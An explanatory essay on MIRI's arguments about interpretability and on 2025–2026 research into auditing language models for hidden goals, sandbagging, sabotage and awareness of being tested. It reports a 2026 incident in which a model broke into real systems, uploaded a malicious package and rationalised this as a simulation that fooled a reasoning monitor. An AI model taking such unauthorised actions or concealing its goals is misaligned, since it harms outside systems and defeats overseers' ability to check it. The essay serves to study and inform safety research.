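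He still thought people would need the theory. People who want to know whether Bob would make a safe dictator can put him in charge of a town for a while, but Bob knows the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour there doesn't show what he will do with an army. Someone who could read an AI's mind might try to put it into the state it would be in if it really had the chance to take over. But they would need a theory of how it thinks to know whether they had succeeded, and the first real test of that theory would come when the AI actually had the chance.

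Soares gives Newton's mechanics as an example of how such a theory can fail. Its predictions were superb for centuries, but a spacecraft guided by it at close to the speed of light would go off course. The few warnings, such as a small error in the predicted orbit of Mercury, were easy to overlook.

### The turn to policy

Soares doubted that regulators could tell a real solution from a false one. He concluded that people should stop developing more powerful AI altogether and look for another route to a good future, such as copying human minds into computers.

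MIRI had begun to act on a similar view that year. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Bourgon explained that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and that the public and politicians had responded to warnings about extinction much more reasonably than MIRI had expected. He thought the policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan he knew of. One colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research remained MIRI's real advantage.

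Yudkowsky clearly changed his position. When a participant in the 2021 chat asked whether frightening the public about AI research might help, Yudkowsky doubted that it would gain more than a short delay, asked what the delay would be for "if we all die at the end", and thought the plan would probably backfire. In 2023 he called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

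The change also weakens one step in the argument of *AGI Ruin*. If a worldwide halt is possible, a tool that shows an AI planning to kill people could be very valuable because it might lead to that halt, even if it does nothing to make the AI safe. Soares took this possibility seriously in an online comment about testing for dangerous abilities. He predicted that developers who discovered they were in trouble would either train against their transparency tools and carry on, or slow down drastically and take another route.

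Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the hope for early warnings in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare AI companies to OceanGate, which took tourists to the wreck of the *Titanic* in a carbon-fibre submersible. The company fitted the hull with sensors and told critics that it would have warning of any damage. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang, and the sensors recorded a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at OceanGate recognised this as an emergency. The submersible made several more dives and imploded in June 2023, killing everyone on board.

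The analogy works well for ambiguous warnings. OceanGate had no theory of carbon-fibre hulls with which to identify dangerous readings, and AI developers similarly do not know which internal signals will matter as a system becomes more intelligent. The analogy works less well for a plan to kill people, which is much easier to recognise than a change in strain. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that AI companies have not reacted meaningfully to the warnings they already have. But they concede in a note that nobody can tell how much of the alarming behaviour in experiments comes from strategic thinking and how much from role-playing. Better interpretability could help settle that question, which would make the result harder for a company to dismiss.

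They have better reason to doubt that everybody would respond. In one passage of the book, a company alerts the government to its dangerous AI, and the people who want caution win the argument. Then a foreign intelligence service steals a copy, and people who are more reckless run it.

MIRI has continued in this direction. At the end of 2025 it still supported a small amount of technical alignment research, but had about seven full-time communications staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI's June 2026 newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, introduces a channel for AI news and analysis and reports six new papers by its technical governance team. In October, MIRI updated a memo that collects signs that the Chinese government is willing to cooperate on governing AI.

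### What the 2025 book adds

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. They discuss interpretability in a chapter called "An Alchemy, Not a Science", according to the supplement's *Resources for Chapter 11*, and treat it in more detail in another part of the supplement, *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*

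Yudkowsky and Soares had a practical reason to explain the state of the field. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI's opaque reasoning, and it later told the British Parliament the same. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was untrue. One of the firm's partners eventually admitted that the claim was false.

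Yudkowsky and Soares write of interpretability, "We are fans of this field." They say that a decade earlier they told a major philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on it if the foundation could find a way. They reasoned that established researchers could easily move into the field, and that a funder could judge the quality of interpretability research more easily than that of MIRI's kind of work. They do not name the foundation or give an exact date, so this recollection is weaker evidence of their earlier views than a document from the time would be. But it fits with Soares's 2015 remark that others were already working on transparency tools.

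Yudkowsky and Soares guess that by early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much funding as work on making AI more capable. They put the field between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to where it would need to be. They give no calculation for this range, which is so wide that it mainly shows they think the field has very far to go.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess program Deep Blue as their standard of comparison. They say that its engineers could have explained the exact meaning of every number in the program, because they would not have included a part without knowing its purpose. This is transparency by design, and interpretability is nowhere near it. Detecting a plan to deceive people might require much less transparency, though Yudkowsky and Soares would add that people also have to know how the plan might change as the system becomes more intelligent.

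The supplement also describes a success. In late 2024 many AI models answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, examined one of them, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. They had recorded which sentences activated each part of the network most strongly, and had trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the model compared the two numbers, some of its most active parts were associated with the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. As a date or a verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the parts associated with dates and Bible verses, the model answered correctly.

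Yudkowsky strongly praised the work because he had never seen anyone correct a model's mistake by finding an influence inside its numbers and removing it. But he pointed out that the same correction would have been trivial in a five-line program, and that it brought people no closer to understanding how language models talk like a person. Knowing roughly what activates millions of parts is also different from knowing everything about what a single part means.

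The model's mistake in this example came from familiar human ideas in a place where no person would have used them, which is odd but hardly "utterly alien". This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because a tool that summarises everything in English will produce an English label even for something that has no good one. The example also slightly supports Soares's warning, because removing the mistake made the model better at arithmetic.

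Yudkowsky and Soares add that people may be studying networks at the wrong level. Someone who asks how a car's differential lets two wheels turn at different speeds needs an explanation in terms of gears, not quantum fields. Similarly, researchers can know everything about a network's weights and training and still be surprised by what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that being able to read an AI's thoughts would not automatically make someone able to change them. They consider interpretability enormously helpful to alignment but "not a full solution".

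### The charge of an unchanging conclusion

Clara Collier, who reviewed the book in *Asterisk Magazine*, argued that MIRI's story had stayed the same even though the technology had changed completely. In his early essays, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that programmers would design by hand and expected its values to go wrong when it improved itself. The book emphasises that developers grow modern AI through training and cannot choose its values directly. Collier asked why training should matter so much to the argument if Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion about hand-designed AI. She also suggested that the change might be good news, because the most capable systems learn from human writing and may absorb human values and ways of thinking.

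Another critic went further, accusing Yudkowsky of still preferring symbolic AI to deep learning in about 2015, but later described this memory as unreliable. In 2008 Yudkowsky had written that traditional symbolic systems would not produce general intelligence even on a computer the size of the Moon.

A MIRI employee replied in an online discussion that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning had never been crucial to Yudkowsky's argument. He had always thought that alignment would be hard even if people thoroughly understood the machine's parts. Deep learning made it harder, because people no longer understood them. Another defender of the book described this as two layers of difficulty. Even a carefully designed AI might change its goals as it reflected on them and improved its own thinking. A trained network has this problem too, and its makers also do not know what goals it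 starts with. On this account, Yudkowsky's conclusion did change, in that he became more pessimistic.

Max Harms of MIRI replied to Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). Collier had said that the argument depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Harms points out that the AI in the book's main scenario cannot improve itself much until it has defeated humanity. He also rejects her claim that Yudkowsky considers work on current AI irrelevant. Harms thinks Yudkowsky would call that work insufficient, and notes that Yudkowsky and Soares have repeatedly praised interpretability researchers. But he admits that MIRI can be abrasive about other people's hopes, which makes the praise easy to miss.

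Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid that people have one chance to deflect. Everything they have learned about spacecraft is useful, but it doesn't give them a second chance. He thinks slow progress would help by giving people more time to learn from weaker systems, but working with those systems can't give them experience with one that is able to take over the world.

MIRI's reply is logically sound, because an argument that never depended on a particular kind of AI does not fail when the kind changes. But this also means that Yudkowsky's forecasts about the technology can be wrong without affecting his conclusion, so critics can fairly ask what evidence would make him less worried. Some of his forecasts were wrong. In 2021, for example, he expected AGI to look more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games, than like GPT-3, because he did not think GPT-3 would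 keep improving with more computing power. The strongest systems of 2026 grew out of language models like GPT-3, although their developers also use reinforcement learning, as MuZero's did.

In 2013, Yudkowsky said that transparency might turn out to be easier than he thought. The estimate in the supplement suggests that in 2025 he did not think this had happened.

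## What reading trained networks had achieved by late 2026

Yudkowsky had predicted that interpretability researchers would be unable to tell people whether an AI was plotting against them. Researchers have since tested a mild version of this by training a language model to have a bad goal and then checking whether other people, or other AIs, can find it.

### Searching for a hidden goal

The best-known test of this kind took place at Anthropic in early 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude, the company's language model, to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score its answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the procedure. Claude was first trained on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, including scoring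 recipes higher if they contained chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advised seeing a doctor. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these flaws and to conceal why it did so.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three that had its weights and training data all found the hidden goal. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find the goal. Amodei reports in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. The experiment does not show how much the tools contributed, because those teams could also search the training data. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this task relied crucially on access to that data. A company auditing its own model has the data too, but a bad goal that arises outside an experiment may not come from any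 document an auditor could find.

In May 2026 Anthropic repeated the test with an AI as the auditor and a new tool, the natural language autoencoder. The tool works on activations, the numbers that a network produces as it processes an input. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few lines of English. A second copy sees only the English and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt activation close to the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure the result as

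share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations / average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the remaining error was 20% to 40% of what a constant guess would give.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditor with this tool but no training data found the hidden goal in 12% to 15% of its attempts. Without the tool, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful attempt, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read the activations behind the answer and found descriptions that mentioned known reward model biases.

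An automated auditor that succeeds 13% of the time can still be useful, because developers can run it many times. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would have about a 75% chance (1 − 0.87^10) of finding the goal at least once. But someone would still have to pick out the correct report, and in a real audit nobody knows the answer beforehand.

The researchers also helped the tool by applying it at a depth in the network where earlier work had already located the concept of reward model bias. When they trained it on a later layer, it picked up particular habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. Auditors that could search the documents about the Oxford study did very well without reading the network.

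In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on a much wider range of models. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator then had ten guesses at each behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool used a second AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, and raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the network.

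Tools that read or altered the network's insides helped with some models and not others. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but made almost no difference on models that had learned it from example conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that even when a tool produced good evidence, an investigator often failed to benefit because it neglected the tool, could not tell the evidence from noise, or failed to form a hypothesis from it. They did not test natural language autoencoders, which came out three months later.

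Practical limits can also keep auditors from looking inside a model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a blind search for models that deliberately underperform. The auditing team did not use sparse autoencoders, because training one for each model would have taken too much time and effort. Researchers now use these networks, the kind Ng described in 2011, to split activations into recognisable concepts. In two of the models, the study's researchers later found concepts that might have suggested deliberate errors, but they still disagreed about how much the autoencoders would have helped.

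Auditors do better when a model does not conceal its behavior. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide their sabotage, so the result has little bearing on the deceptive systems that worry Yudkowsky and Hubinger.

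### Whether the descriptions are true

A description in plain English is easy to believe, but training a natural language autoencoder does not directly reward true descriptions. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contained enough information to pick out the right activation. A library shelf number likewise identifies a book without describing its contents.

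Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. They found that the tool often invented details, such as naming a particular Korean chronicle when the text was only about Korean historical records. Deleting a true claim from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. They therefore look for themes that recur at several points in a text and confirm them with other methods.

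The dispute matters most for claims about what a model believes. Anthropic used the tool to check whether Claude suspected it was being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the descriptions showed signs of this suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations. If Claude behaves well partly because it suspects a test, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

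Nobody can directly observe a network's suspicion that it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that ought to affect it. Signs of suspicion usually became rarer when they rewrote test questions to look more like ordinary requests. The signs also became more or less common when the researchers pushed the network's activations towards or away from the idea of a test. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state that only registered artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way. They are right that the experiments do not establish that the network believes it is being tested. Still, knowing that the network distinguishes tests from real use already helps someone decide how far to trust a test.

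In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used questions with known answers, such as asking a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English. The model guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essays, so the autoencoder had recovered information that the model had but could not readily report. The result was the same when the model guessed when a book was written or how old a blog's author was.

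The tool made less progress on another question. Bazzani and Mossing showed the model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If the model answered wrongly, they asked the tool whether the mark had misled the model. They could check this by removing the mark and asking the model again. The tool's performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They also cite an experiment in which several such tools, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a changed prompt would change a model's behaviour.

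Soares raised the same difficulty with the example of Bob the dictator. Reading an AI's present state may not reveal how it would act if it really had the chance to take over.

### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet around it as a simulation.

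The investigators wanted to know whether that reasoning was sincere. They applied the natural language autoencoder to 234 actions in which the model had referred to a simulation. For 44 of them (19%), the autoencoder's description indicated that the environment was real. For example, the model wrote about a simulated payment page, but the description referred to a real one. Using a second tool, the investigators found that the model represented words such as "perhaps" slightly more strongly when it was calling its surroundings simulated.

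Anthropic considers these readings inconclusive on their own and only "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It found similar hints that the model was rationalising in 4% of its answers to later questions. But it notes that the model was writing an argument for carrying on, so a tool that reported "building a justification for continuing" might only have been describing the text.

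The investigators learned more from simpler experiments. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs it had received during the incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. This gap is good evidence of bias, and finding it required no access to the network's internals. Anthropic trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than internal readings, mainly because researchers have less experience interpreting the readings.

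However, a model's written reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tried out one such monitor, which would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it, too, accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. A tool that does not depend on the model's account would be valuable, but natural language autoencoders take too much compute to run on every word of a long transcript.

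Anthropic's pre-release audits had not warned of misbehaviour this serious. Better detection of hidden goals might not have helped, because the investigators found no goal beyond the assigned task. Mythos 5 was trying to win the exercise and was reckless about the consequences. Yudkowsky's warnings focus on systems with plans of their own, and an inspector who looked only for such plans could have approved Mythos 5.

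### How a model adds 36 and 59

Other researchers try to explain how a network reaches its answers, whether or not anything is wrong with it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a more readable substitute for part of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million "features", units that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They traced how the features influenced each other on the way to an answer, then checked the result by suppressing or swapping the same features in the original model and observing what it did.

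When Haiku calculates 36 + 59, it works along two paths at once. On the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. On the other path, which deals only with the last digits, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates one for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths give the correct answer, 95, which is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

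When asked how it had done the sum, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, and Haiku had presumably learned the explanation from texts about arithmetic. Yudkowsky had argued to Amodei in 2013 that an AI's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, and this exchange is a harmless example of why.

The last-digit feature is also active in text that contains no written sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* for which Haiku had to supply the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ending in 9 plus ending in 9", Haiku wrote 1998, as their account of the mechanism predicts, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. A wrong account would be unlikely to predict the result so exactly.

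Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a different account of addition in three other models. They found that these models represent numbers along a helix, a curve shaped like a spring, and they propose that the models add numbers much as one adds times on a clock. Suppose that every ten units make a full turn. To add 36 and 59, note that 36 ends six tenths of the way round and 59 ends nine tenths. These add up to one and a half turns, which ends halfway round, so the last digit is 5. The two accounts may describe different mechanisms, or similar ones at different levels of detail.

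Arithmetic is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small fraction of what the network was doing. They warn that finding nothing dangerous with this method would be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Yudkowsky's market

Yudkowsky had set a test for discoveries of this kind on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on forecasts. He asked whether, by the end of 2026, anyone would have uncovered a useful internal pattern in a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. He chose that year to represent the time before deep learning, and he decides the result by his own judgement. On 9 May 2026, the market probability of a yes was 26%.

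He explains the standard with an experiment in which researchers found where a language model stored the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in France and changed the location to Rome. The altered model could then give directions from Berlin to a tower in Rome. He does not count this discovery, because programmers had stored such facts in AI systems long before 2006 and the researchers had not explained how the model worked out directions. He also would not count a finding that a network had reinvented an older statistical method. He wants to know what allows language models to do things that no earlier AI could, such as talk like a person.

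Haiku's method of addition would probably fail this test. The combination is surprising, but its parts are a rough estimate and a memorised table of single-digit sums. The helix comes somewhat closer to passing, although psychologists described musical pitch as a helix well before 2006. Lindsey and colleagues also found that Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it. They call this working backwards from a goal and note its older name, "backward chaining", which comes from the symbolic AI that preceded deep learning.

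This forecast will probably fail, but that would matter less for safety than it first appears, because what an auditor most wants to find is an intention to deceive people. That idea was already familiar in 2006, so a tool that found such an intention would not satisfy Yudkowsky's terms. The market is a better test of whether anyone understands why language models are so capable. People may need that understanding to predict how a more capable model will behave.

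### From reading a model to repairing it

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that finding a bad plan in one system does not allow people to build a better one. The successful repairs so far have been small. Lindsey and colleagues examined the model with the hidden goal and found features for reward model bias. One was active in all 100 short conversations they tested, but in only one of 100 cases when they presented the same text outside a conversation. It was active even when the subject had nothing to do with the biases.

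They then suppressed these features. In one example, the model tended to finish a requested poem with an extra verse about having written it. Suppression reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12%. In another, the model ended an answer about law schools by urging the user to call the emergency services in 42% of samples and to vote in 56%. Suppression reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

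The model's habit of adding chocolate to recipes was harder to attribute to the hidden goal. Training had rewarded the habit directly, and most of the influence came from features for ordinary ingredients, independently of the goal. Stronger interference with the bias features did change the model's one-word suggestion for a soup from chocolate to vegetables. But the case shows that a bad goal can leave habits in other parts of a network, so removing the goal might not remove everything it caused.

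Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried editing a text description of the network's activations rather than individual features. Where the tool described Claude Opus 4.6 as planning to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the text to "mouse", converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the network. Claude then changed its rhyme about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. This method can show that a description is related to the model's behaviour, but it is too unreliable to depend on for control.

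The more practical repair involved the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model fixating on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker, well before it wrote a foreign word. This led researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. As Olah had hoped in 2019, reading the network showed developers why a system had gone wrong. However, they already knew to look for a problem because it was visible in the model's answers.

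Developers could also use the readings in training. Experiments suggest that training against a detector sometimes produces a better-behaved model and sometimes one that evades the detector, depending on the training setup.

Most improvement still comes from other methods. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the later Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks the probable cause is a change in its training tasks. It tested this by adding more alignment tasks and measuring the model's behaviour, which showed less biased reasoning.

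### What the laboratories aimed for

Amodei's essay of April 2025 describes interpretability as in a race against advances in AI. He wanted a kind of brain scan for AI that could reliably reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power, and he was willing to bet strongly that it would exist within five to ten years. But he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people not to understand how such systems work. Anthropic therefore aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027.

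He was encouraged by the speed of recent progress. Researchers had found more than 30 million features in one medium-sized model, although he thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. He asked other companies to invest more. He also favoured restricting sales of advanced chips to China, partly because a lead of one or two years might give researchers time to finish the scanner.

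Nanda's team at Google DeepMind became less ambitious in the same year. In March 2025 it reported that sparse autoencoders had done worse than a much simpler tool at recognising harmful requests, particularly requests unlike the training examples, and it cut back its work on autoencoders. By December the team was no longer mainly aiming to reverse engineer networks almost completely. It had found progress disappointing, and it thought that without a practical test that could prove them wrong, researchers could too easily convince themselves that they understood a network. It preferred to start from a specific safety problem and use whatever method worked best.

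The audits of 2026 mostly support DeepMind's doubts about sparse autoencoders, which helped little in either AuditBench or Anthropic's repeat of the hidden-goal test. They give more support to Amodei's broader hope, since auditors using natural language autoencoders, a tool that did not exist when he wrote, found the goal without the training data. Bazzani and Mossing describe these autoencoders as common in audits before release. For example, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used them to find cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about how its work would be graded, although neither the task nor the model's answer mentioned grading.

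With about a year left, Anthropic was still some way from its 2027 goal. In its September assessment, it wrote that finding a model's most concerning behaviour before release "remains challenging". It also supported a coordinated and verifiable slowing of frontier development, partly on the grounds that alignment and security need to mature faster than AI's abilities. MIRI wants a complete halt, but the two organisations now agree that the research needs more time than the industry's current pace allows.

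### Theorems and concepts

The methods behind these results draw very little on agent theory, so the results give little support to MIRI's old claim that theory must come first. Sparse autoencoders came from signal processing, according to Amodei. A natural language autoencoder uses ordinary regression and reinforcement learning to reduce reconstruction error. Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to biology and their tools to a microscope. None of these methods depends on a theorem about logical uncertainty, decision theory or agents that reason about their successors.

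Researchers do, however, describe what they find in terms of goals, plans and beliefs. Lindsey and colleagues identify planning by checking whether a network considers several alternatives and whether its preference among them affects what it does. This resembles the definition of an optimiser in Hubinger's 2019 paper on learned optimisation. Looking for a network's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested also fits that paper's account of deception, in which a network must first have some idea of its training. Hubinger, now at Anthropic, is one of Fraser-Taliente's co-authors. But goals and planning were standard subjects in AI long before MIRI existed, so their use is weak evidence of MIRI's influence.

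Researchers still lack a theory for deciding what a network believes. In the Mythos 5 case, the model's statements, activations and actions supported different conclusions about what it believed, and investigators had no agreed way to choose among them. Šekrst and Geld raise the same problem about an experiment in which researchers edited a description so that Claude appeared to expect rewards for different answers, and its answers changed. The altered state might have been a belief, a record of its instructions or just a tendency to give certain answers. More accurate readings would not settle which, because people would first have to say how a belief in a network differs from the other two. MIRI's researchers had hoped that deconfusion would answer such questions, but the theory they produced has not yet given auditors a usable test.
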